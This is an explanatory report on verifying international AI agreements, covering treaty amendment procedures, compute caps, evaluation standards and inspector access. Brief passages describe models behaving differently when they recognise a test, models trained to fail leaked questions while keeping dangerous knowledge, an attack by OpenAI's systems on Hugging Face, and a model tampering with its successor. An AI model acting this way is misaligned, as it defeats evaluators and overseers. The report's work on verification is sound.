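| Tacit acceptance (shipping safety) | Circulate a proposal, adopt it by two-thirds, wait for objections | 24 months | More than a third of states, or states with half the world's merchant tonnage |

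A *framework* agreement lets states agree on a goal before they agree on limits. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised mainly to study the ozone layer and cooperate. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 added binding cuts and entered into force in January 1989, nearly four years after the convention. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks this sequence would be wrong for AI, because ozone loss was slow and roughly linear while AI development is fast and exponential.

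A *technical annex* keeps detail out of a treaty's main text. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if the executive council recommends a change to an annex, the change is approved unless a state objects within 90 days. It takes effect 180 days after the parties learn of its approval, unless they choose another period. The one prominent test of this procedure began in October 2018, after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, when the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok agents to the convention's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. After an objection, the matter went to the full conference. The change took effect in June 2020, 20 months after the proposal, even though hardly anybody would defend these chemicals in public.

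Annexes can change faster when a treaty has only two parties. The INF Treaty's inspection procedures were in a separate memorandum, which a standing commission of the two sides could amend whenever it met. The U.S. State Department counted 26 sessions and 16 amendments over 13 years. New START had a similar commission, which met at least twice a year. Both commissions could amend procedures without a waiting period, but neither could rewrite the basic obligations.

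The Montreal Protocol's *adjustments* go further, because they can tighten the obligations themselves. The secretariat circulates a proposal six months before a meeting. The parties try for consensus, and if they fail, a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries can decide. Six months after notification, the new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it, without ratification. The 1987 text only halved the use of chlorofluorocarbons. An adjustment in 1990 turned the cut into a full phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. Adjustments work only for substances already on the list, so adding hydrofluorocarbons required a formal amendment, which the parties adopted in 2016 and which entered into force in 2019.

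Shipping law uses *tacit acceptance*, under which an amendment binds unless enough states object. Under an earlier version of the main convention on safety at sea, two-thirds of the parties had to accept each amendment explicitly, and the amendments of the late 1960s and early 1970s never entered into force. The 1974 convention switched to tacit acceptance. States get at least six months' notice of a proposal, then normally two years to object, which they can shorten to one, and the amendment takes effect six months later. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used the procedure to bring in a security code for ships and ports. Even this urgent measure took almost 19 months to take effect, from its adoption in December 2002 to July 2004.

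Adjustments and tacit acceptance are fast because no single state can hold up the rest. An agreement between two states loses that advantage, since either one can block a change by objecting. The two states can still decide what happens when they disagree, and whether the old rule or the new one applies during the disagreement may matter more than the length of any waiting period.

### When better algorithms overtake a threshold

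A compute threshold would test these procedures, because training a model to a given capability takes less compute over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a treaty caps training at 10^24 operations, then after *t* years a run of 10^24/3^*t* operations would produce a model as capable as the cap originally allowed.

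Suppose A, B and fifty other members have a treaty that caps runs at 10^24 operations from January 2027 and uses the Montreal adjustment procedure. In January 2028, evaluators find that runs a third of that size now produce equally capable models, and B proposes a new cap of 3.3 × 10^23. The members vote in July, and the new cap takes effect in January 2029. By then, 1.1 × 10^23 operations are enough to produce equally capable models, so the new cap is already three times too high, even though nobody delayed the process. Under the shipping procedure, it would be nine times too high. With the 90-day silence period alone, it would be about 30% too high.

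B could avoid some of this by proposing the figure that will be right when the change takes effect. Better still, the members could agree on a timetable, as countries did for chlorofluorocarbons. The cap would fall by about 9% a month unless the members decided otherwise, and they would need adjustments only to correct the rate. Such a timetable would be sensible in any treaty with a compute threshold and would add one line to the text.

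A timetable for lowering the compute cap would not deal with sudden jumps in efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, or nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. The cap would also become harder to enforce as it fell. If it fell threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 operations would reach 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do that much computing in around a week. Inspectors would have to find clusters of that size all over the world, rather than watch a few hundred large data centres.

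An adjustment also cannot help if training compute stops being the right thing to measure. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer before responding. A cap on training compute does not limit this, so the members would need a full amendment to cover it, just as the Montreal parties needed one to cover hydrofluorocarbons.

### What the AI proposals say about revision

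A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop AI development well short of *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require American and Chinese inspectors to approve smaller runs above 10^22. Developers could use at most 10^23 operations to train older models further. The limits are strict enough that they would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

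Their rules would allow much faster revision than those of any treaty in the tables above. The head of a technical body could change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. If both agreed, they could amend even the main text without a vote by the other parties. Conferences every three years would review the whole agreement, but the authors suggest that even this interval may be too long.

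Thirty days is quick enough for ordinary progress, since the threshold would drift by only about 9% in that time. The veto is a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as protection against pressure to loosen the limits, which it is, but it makes tightening them just as hard. If an American company found a much more efficient training method and the technical body cut the threshold in response, the US government could restore the old one by withholding its approval for a month. The drafters could change the default so that an emergency cut stays in place until both governments agree to lift it. It is unclear whether either government would then sign, because the veto, according to Scher and colleagues, reflects the two countries' actual power over AI.

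*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has much of the same wording but handles the veto differently. Its council has 15 members, and if they cannot reach consensus on an emergency change within 24 hours, a majority decides. Amendments to the main text need every state's acceptance, but if the council recommends an amendment, it passes unless a state rejects it within 90 days. Under these rules, neither the United States nor China alone could block a lower threshold, which would probably make both less willing to join.

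Scher and colleagues also propose slowing the drift by banning research into better training methods, which cause it. A successful ban would reduce the need for frequent revision. But inspectors would find the ban much harder to check than a cap on compute, because researchers can work out a new algorithm without a large data centre.

Finke addresses the opposite problem of when to relax the limits. He assumes a compute cap agreed by China and the members of NATO, and looks for guidance in earlier treaties on arms, climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover states that want to leave early.

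Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the term by two years or let the agreement end. Finke also considers simpler tests and finds faults in each. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, for instance, but developers could spend the last year preparing to race. An absence of AI accidents would be weak evidence of what happens once the limits are lifted, and somebody who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose.

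A state could also withdraw at four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory could respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. The Partial Test Ban requires three months' notice. *A Tentative Draft* requires twelve, and the departing state must give up or disable its large AI clusters before leaving. That would make withdrawal safer for everyone else, but a state that has decided to leave may not cooperate.

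If developers can do three times as much with the same compute each year, a cap left unchanged for five years would end up permitting work that originally took 243 times as much compute. Finke acknowledges that a cap of this kind would not pause AI progress. Because a fixed cap becomes looser over time, the new organisation would have to consider lowering it long before it finished deciding when to raise it.

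### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have not begun negotiating anything like these drafts. American and Chinese officials discussed AI when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. That week President Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A few days later, the White House announced a standing US-China dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The channel has no means of verification, since each government reports only on itself.

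The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. So there is no agreed wording to verify, let alone a way to verify it. Even with a text, outsiders would find human involvement in a military decision about as hard to check as anything in this field.

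The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November, comes closer. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. But the signatories set no deadlines or common risk limits, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Outside testing is a way to check companies, but the agreement gives no government a right to check another. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

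On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That oversight could include verification, but so far Guterres has only requested it. The most specific call for states to check one another came from the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, who proposed to the UN Security Council in September that countries start with small agreements all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and a global alert system would follow.

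Washington and Beijing have started with incident alerts, which are easier to agree on than inspections because neither country has to let anyone in. An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. New START took almost a year to reach signature, even with only two parties and an earlier treaty to copy from. A global text by Guterres's deadline of November 2027 is plausible if it is a framework like the Vienna Convention on ozone, with limits and inspections left to later protocols. The first protocol to that convention took another two and a half years to negotiate.

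## Writing the technical standards

Once diplomats have agreed that developers must test their models, specialists have to write the procedure for running the tests. This published procedure, called a *technical standard*, lets separate laboratories get comparable results. An international standard can take three years to write, while in 2026 most flagship models had a successor within two to three months. Governments have found faster alternatives, but the resulting texts have less legal force or cover less.

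### What two laboratories have to agree on

Suppose countries A and B have set a limit of 50% on a test of weapons knowledge. A's evaluators report that a model scored 20%, which is within the limit. B's evaluators give the same model the same questions and report 89%, which is over it. Both reports can be honest if the evaluators allowed different numbers of attempts. Say the model has a one-in-five chance of answering any question correctly on each independent attempt. If A's evaluators allow one attempt per question, the expected score is 20%. If B's evaluators allow ten and count a question as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is 1 − (1 − 0.2)^10, or 89%.

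A standard has to fix many settings besides the number of attempts. Many of these appear in *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of government testing bodies. Evaluators first have to define what they are measuring. "Weapons knowledge" could mean answering exam questions in virology or correcting a novice's mistakes in a laboratory, and a model might be good at only one of these. Then they have to choose tools and prompts. A model with internet access, for example, may look up the answers. Evaluators also decide how long the model may reason before answering, whether its safeguards are on, and whose servers run it. The choice of servers matters because the same model sometimes performs noticeably differently from one hosting company to another.

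The Network recommends giving every model identical instructions only for some purposes, though scoring should always be identical. To find out what a model can do, evaluators need to adapt their prompts to it, because a prompt that suits one model may get poor answers from another. This is called *capability elicitation*. A and B want to know whether a model could be dangerous, so they need a good deal of elicitation, and their standard has to state how much. Otherwise A's evaluators could keep a model under the limit by not trying very hard.

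Evaluators should divide the questions into separate sets, because the Network counts tuning on the final questions among the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80% for improving prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. The split makes the final score less precise, since a test of 200 questions leaves only about 50 for it. That gives a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way, so a model that scored 40% could have a true score above the 50% limit. With 1,000 questions in the final set, the margin shrinks to about three points. A and B would still need a rule for scores whose margin of error includes the limit.

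Reports have to state the versions of the model and the test, the settings, and the uncertainty of the result. Evaluators should also keep full logs of what the model received and what it answered. B could not tell from a score of 20% alone whether the model lacked the knowledge, refused to answer or put correct answers in the wrong format.

### How long an international standard takes

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish standards on computing, including ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how organisations manage AI. The voting periods below come from Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course for people who work on standards.

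| Stage | What happens | Time for voting |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members decide whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 at the fastest |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | None |
| Committee | The committee seeks consensus on the draft | 8 weeks, up to 16 if needed; can be skipped |
| Enquiry | National standards bodies vote on the draft | 8 weeks for translation, then 12 weeks |
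| Approval | National standards bodies vote on the final text | 8 weeks; skipped by default |
| Publication | ISO prepares and publishes the standard | None |

Standards Norway says developing an ISO standard takes up to 36 months by the default route and as little as nine by the shortest. That period starts only after a vote on the proposal, in which ISO requires a simple majority of the committee's participating members. At least five of those members must also actively support the project and nominate experts. When there is no final vote, ISO allows about four months for publication.

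On the default three-year route, voting, translation and publication take about ten months after the proposal is approved, so experts spend most of the three years writing the text and arguing about it. The shortest route takes nine months and goes straight from proposal to enquiry. Its fixed steps take more than eight of those months, which leaves almost no time for writing, so it suits a text that is already finished. A and B could use this route by having their testing bodies write and try out a procedure first, and submitting it to ISO only once it works.

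Standards are also slow to revise. Committees generally review them at least every five years, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*. At the rate METR measured, time horizons would grow about a thousandfold during a 36-month project. A standard that named particular tasks would probably be useless by the time it was published, but an instruction to keep the final questions separate would still be sound.

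### Europe's late standards

The European Union has tried writing AI standards under a legal deadline. Its AI Act has special rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that follows a *harmonised standard* gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning the authorities have to prove that its system breaks the law. The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for ten areas, including risk management, data quality and cybersecurity.

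The completion date has moved repeatedly.

| When | Who gave the date | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | European Commission, in its first request | 30 April 2025 |
| August 2024 | Sebastian Hallensleben, chair of the drafting committee | End of 2025 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC | 2026 |
| June 2025 | European Commission, in a replacement request | 31 August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC's technical boards | Last quarter of 2026 |

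Hallensleben gave his estimate to Brandstätter (2024) for *Deadline for AI standards to be postponed, EU standards chief says*, and Kroet (2025) reported the April 2025 estimate in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. Two months later, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) acknowledged that the work was significantly delayed and the subject technically complex and new, but allowed only ten more weeks. The new deadline suited the Act's timetable, under which the main high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, much better than the state of the drafts.

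In October 2025 the two bodies changed their procedure so that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a draft then did well in the public enquiry, the bodies would publish it without a formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version. This saves time and is defensible if the next version follows soon. A month later the Commission was still pressing for the "long-overdue" standards at a meeting in Copenhagen, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

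The first standard, EN 18286, was approved in June 2026 according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, or on 12 July according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. It covers quality management, meaning how a company governs, documents and maintains its AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first parts of a larger set. The Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October, the step that confers the presumption of conformity. That was almost 41 months after the first request and more than 17 months after the original deadline.

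By then legislators had postponed the law's deadlines. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities among its reasons. It postponed the rules for uses such as hiring and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

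A and B could easily end up in the same position. If their duty to test begins only when a standard is ready, a government that dislikes the duty can delay it by sending obstructive experts to the standards committee. They could avoid this by naming an existing procedure, however crude, that applies until the standard is finished.

International verification standards may be even harder to write than Europe's experience suggests, because EN 18286 covers a company's internal processes and contains no test of dangerous abilities. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the European Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the Act's and requested a new one. Two rival governments would probably find more such mismatches. The openness of the EU's work is also in dispute. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development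 of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the work more transparent.

### A code of practice in under a year

The EU instead used a code of practice for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, almost a year after the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Even the code was late. In April 2025, PYMNTS's *EU AI Act Technical Standards Delayed Until Next Year* (2025) reported that disagreements over copyright and risk assessment had pushed the final version back to May, and it came out two months after that.

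The code was quicker to write partly because experts appointed by the Commission wrote it, without ballots of national standards bodies. But it has less legal force. Signing is voluntary, and a company that follows the code gets no presumption of conformity. The European Parliament and Council do confirm that a company can rely on an approved code to show how it meets its obligations.

The code's chapter on safety and security requires evaluations to have internal validity (the score reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (somebody else can get the same result). These requirements should still make sense for future models. But A's and B's evaluators could both meet them using entirely different questions, so the requirements would not be enough to make the two scores comparable.

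### The Network's seven months

The Network consists of government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and have since run joint testing exercises. In December 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, hosted members and companies in San Diego to discuss how to run automated evaluations.

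Their statement appeared on 13 February 2026. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. For example, evaluators should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, include estimates of uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. Hardly anyone would object to these principles, which is probably why ten members could agree on them in about two months. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls even this agreement a "preliminary consensus".

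The statement's five open questions cover most of what A and B would dispute. Members had not agreed on whether an evaluation needs a *risk model*, a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm. They also had not settled what to test first with limited money and staff, which details to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a complete AI system and not only the model inside it.

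The best-practice guide followed in July, when the Network met in Seoul. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also points to members' papers on three of the open questions. Singapore's institute covered the testing of complete systems. France's institute recommended deciding first which results would change a decision, then starting with light tests. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible but withholding material such as test questions on biological weapons or working methods for defeating safeguards. That is sensible advice for an open publication, but in a treaty B would want to see exactly the questions that A has the best reasons to withhold.

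Seven months from first meeting to finished guide is fast for ten governments. They managed it partly by building on a draft that NIST had already written, and partly by choosing the easiest kind of evaluation. The guide covers tests in which a computer, often another language model, marks the answers, and only tests that already exist. It leaves out:

- AI agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks
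- attempts to get past a model's safeguards
- measurements of how a model tends to behave
- studies of how much a model helps people compared with, say, an internet search
- the interpretation of results

A rule against helping novices build weapons would need nearly everything on that list. With this guide alone, B's evaluators could produce a trustworthy score but would not know what score is too high.

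Some problems remain even for simple tests. The Network has not settled whether a cheaper version of an evaluation is acceptable, or which steps a small team should drop. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Evaluators can report when a model says it is being tested, but they have no established way to measure whether it has recognised a test without saying so. A's evaluators could follow the guide exactly and still describe behaviour that disappears after release.

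The guide is also voluntary, and China is not a member. According to NIST, CAISI takes part to promote practices that reflect American values and to counter authoritarian influence. Beijing is unlikely to adopt a guide described in those terms. But the advice is mostly about statistics and careful record-keeping, so Chinese evaluators could follow it without joining.

The Network plans further guides, with agents as a priority. The *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, offers another model for staying current. Its first edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, with two short updates in October and November 2025 on new capabilities and on safeguards. The report is much easier to update than a standard because it doesn't oblige governments to do anything, but the same format could work for a standard's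 explanatory parts.

### A slow procedure with a fast test set

A natural compromise is to have a standard that changes slowly set the procedure, including how to divide the questions, how many attempts to allow and what to report, while a technical body replaces the questions whenever they stop being useful. Treaty annexes are based on the same idea.

SWE-bench Verified shows how soon a benchmark can become outdated. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with the creators of an earlier version. It contained 500 real problems from public software projects, which human developers had checked. A model had to write a fix, and automatic tests decided whether the fix worked. AI developers soon quoted their scores at almost every launch. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training,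 and many of the automatic tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The benchmark had lasted 18 months, half the time that ISO's default route allows for writing a standard.

A test can leak without anyone cheating. The SWE-bench problems and their solutions were on the public internet, where developers collect training data. Suppose that a model could solve 40% of a test's questions without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to 30% of them. It will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58%. Under A and B's limit of 50%, the leak would make a permissible model look dangerous. A leak could also make a dangerous model look permissible, which is more worrying. If a company in A gets hold of the questions, it can train its model to fail those particular ones and leave the dangerous knowledge in place.

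Faulty marking also makes the best models harder to tell apart. If it rejects correct answers to one question in ten, a perfect model scores 90%, and the best models bunch together just below that. The Network calls a test *saturated* when it no longer separates the high scorers. Saturation matters less for a legal limit than for a league table, since A and B mainly need the test to be accurate around 50%. But once every new model scores above 50%, the limit no longer distinguishes between them. The two governments then need harder questions and a new limit, and choosing that limit is a political decision.

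When the questions change, new scores also can't be compared directly with old ones. The Network recommends version numbers in which a change to the first digit marks a significant redesign. B then knows not to compare scores across the two versions, but to convert one score into the other, evaluators have to run the same models on both. If models that score 50% on the old version score about 30% on the new one, a limit of 50% becomes a limit of about 30%. This method fails if the old questions have already leaked, because the old scores are then too high. It also requires access to older models, and companies now withdraw some of these within six months. Evaluators therefore need to introduce each new version while the old one still works, so they have to start writing it long before it is clearly needed.

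The Network recommends keeping the questions private, which slows the leaks. This is harder between rivals, because B's questions have to reach a model that runs on servers in A. Confidential computing might hide the questions if both governments trusted the chips. Otherwise, B should assume that it can use each question only once. If four companies each released a model every two months, single-use tests of 200 questions would require 4,800 new questions a year. Writing that many is feasible for programming but daunting for biology, where experts have to write and check each one. A and B could share the work by each writing half the questions. Before testing, each side could send the other a cryptographic commitment to its half, so that neither could change its questions after seeing the model.

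The compromise looks sound as long as new models are better versions of the old ones. It is weaker when AI changes in kind, because the procedure then becomes outdated too. The Network finished a guide to question-and-answer tests in a year when developers were selling their flagship models as agents. An agent's score depends heavily on the software framework around it, as GPT-6 Astra's did on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. Even with new questions, a procedure for question sets gives evaluators no guidance on which framework to use.

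A and B would also have to decide who may change the test. Giving either government a veto would cause the same trouble as it does with compute thresholds. It would be better to let the technical body issue new versions on a fixed schedule, with each taking effect unless both governments object.

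## Getting inspectors and evaluators inside in time

Even after A and B agree on a rule and a test procedure, B's evaluators still have to reach the model, which is in a building A controls. Arms inspectors have worked with notice periods as short as two hours. Although nobody involved was hostile, nine weeks passed at OpenAI this autumn between the chief executive's promise to let outside evaluators in and the first signed agreements.

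### How nuclear inspectors set their timetable

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. It plans its visits around *conversion time*, which is how long a country would need to turn a given material into the finished metal parts of a bomb, rather than around how often a plant produces something. From this it derives a *timeliness goal*, which is how soon inspectors should notice that roughly one bomb's worth of material is missing (8 kilograms for plutonium).

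| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The agency's goal of inspecting plutonium metal monthly leaves more time between visits than a country would need to make bomb parts from it. A country that diverted the metal the day after an inspection could have the parts ready almost three weeks before the inspectors came back. The agency presumably settled for a month because weekly visits to every store would cost too much. At large reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium in bulk, inspectors stay on site while the plant runs.

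The IAEA gives a week's notice of routine inspections at most plants, and 24 hours' notice where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. Many countries have also accepted the Additional Protocol, a stronger set of rules from 1997 that requires them to open further locations within 24 hours, or within two hours if inspectors are already at the same site.

### How long a host can make inspectors wait

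| Arrangement | Time from notice to entry | What the host may hide |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Additional Protocol | 24 hours, or 2 at a site already under inspection | Commercial secrets and weapons-relevant designs |
| New START | 32 hours' notice before the team lands, then travel to the base | The design of warheads, under covers |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | 12 hours' notice before the team lands, then up to 108 hours | Equipment and data unrelated to chemical weapons |
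| 2015 Iran deal, undeclared site | Up to 24 days | Iran could first offer other ways to settle the question |

New START inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after arriving in the country, so the host had little time to hide anything there. The base's crew could cover the warheads because the inspectors only needed to count them, not learn how they worked.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can stop it. No state has requested one. After a request, the two sides may spend days arguing over the site's perimeter. Once inside, inspectors normally have 84 hours, and the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. A chemical inspector can still take samples under these rules, but an AI inspector would have nothing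 to inspect.

The Iran deal gave inspectors daily access to the enrichment plant at Natanz and a slower route into sites that Iran had not declared. If the IAEA suspected such a site, it had to explain its concern and request access, and it then had 14 days to agree on terms with Iran. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to decide, by at least five votes, and Iran had three more days to comply. Uranium particles linger in dust and soil, so 24 days is mostly too short to clean up a site where uranium was handled, though critics of the deal thought it was long enough. In 2020 Iran kept inspectors out of two sites for more than half a year, and the samples they then took still showed traces of processed uranium.

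A deleted training log leaves no traces like those in the uranium case. A and B could partly make up for this if A's companies sent B a cryptographic commitment to their logs each day. If a company later deleted or rewrote a log, it could not produce a file that matched the commitment.

### What conversion time would mean for a model

The equivalent for AI is how long A would need to get from what the agreement allows to what it forbids. That depends on the route. The time for a training run is *C*/(*N* × *r*), where *C* is the number of operations it takes, *N* the number of chips and *r* the operations each chip performs per second. Take a run of 10^27 operations on 100,000 H100 chips, at about 10^15 operations a second each. It lasts 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. (Real runs get less out of each H100, though newer chips are faster.)

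| What A would have to do | Rough time |
|---|---|
| Copy a finished model of a trillion weights over a fast connection | 13 minutes |
| Post-train an existing model with a tenth of the original compute | 12 days |
| Train a new frontier model in an existing data centre | 4 months |
| Build a hidden data centre, then train there | 8 months |

The copying time assumes one byte per weight and a transfer rate of ten gigabits a second, and the construction time is Finke's four months. By the IAEA's logic, B would need to visit large data centres every few months to catch a new training run, but every week or two to catch forbidden post-training. No schedule of visits would catch someone copying a model's weights. If the treaty is meant to prevent copying, B's people have to be on site before training finishes, and somebody has to guard the weights afterwards.

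These times don't depend on how often the company releases models, but they shrink as chips and algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, the 116 days become 39 after one year and 13 after two. A visiting schedule that was adequate when the treaty was signed would be far too slow two years later, which is an argument for keeping inspectors on site.

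### Visits at release, or people who stay

Most outside checks of AI models have been timed to model releases. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists two assessments of particular models between January and late September 2026, one of GPT-5.6 Sol and one of Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI and Anthropic released eleven flagship models in that time.

Such checks also miss harm that occurs before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by another evaluator, Apollo Research, cites the attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI company Hugging Face as an example, and adds that a model could tamper with its own successor. Many risks also depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator cannot see by questioning the model.

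A check tied to release also lets the company choose when the inspectors come. Suppose A's company launches a model every 60 days and B's evaluators spend the ten days before each launch on site. A forbidden two-week training run that began on a random day would overlap with a visit 40% of the time. But a deliberate cheat would start the run the day after the evaluators left and finish before they returned. Four one-day visits on random, unannounced days in each 60-day period would catch the run about 65% of the time, with fewer than half the inspector-days. Inspectors stationed there permanently would do better still, if they could see what the chips were running.

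Periodic reviews of a whole company are a middle option. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of what the companies were releasing. Reviews of documents can lag badly, though. METR (2026) also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic issued in February and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was weak evidence. The review came out on 8 May, three weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.7.

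### METR inside Anthropic

A *resident evaluator* is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside an AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access in September, comparing the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October. The company says it aims to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself.

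Six staff from the evaluator METR have company hardware and a place to work at Anthropic. Their access to internal tools and systems is almost the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* ("Anthropic gives six people from the evaluator METR employee-level access") (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move in at Anthropic") (2026). But it can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic.

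METR had been working at Anthropic since August, already studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, and drew on about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, compute and headcount. METR's researchers concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

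The report appeared on 5 November, twelve weeks after the work began. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 during those weeks, and Fable 5.2 four days after the report. The delay hardly matters for assessing the company's overall rate of progress, but a twelve-week review of whether one particular model was safe to release would have taken longer than the average gap between Fable models.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and say which findings depended on the missing evidence. Anthropic said the redacted material could have helped other developers move faster. That is probably true, and a government in B's position would have the same reason to want the material.

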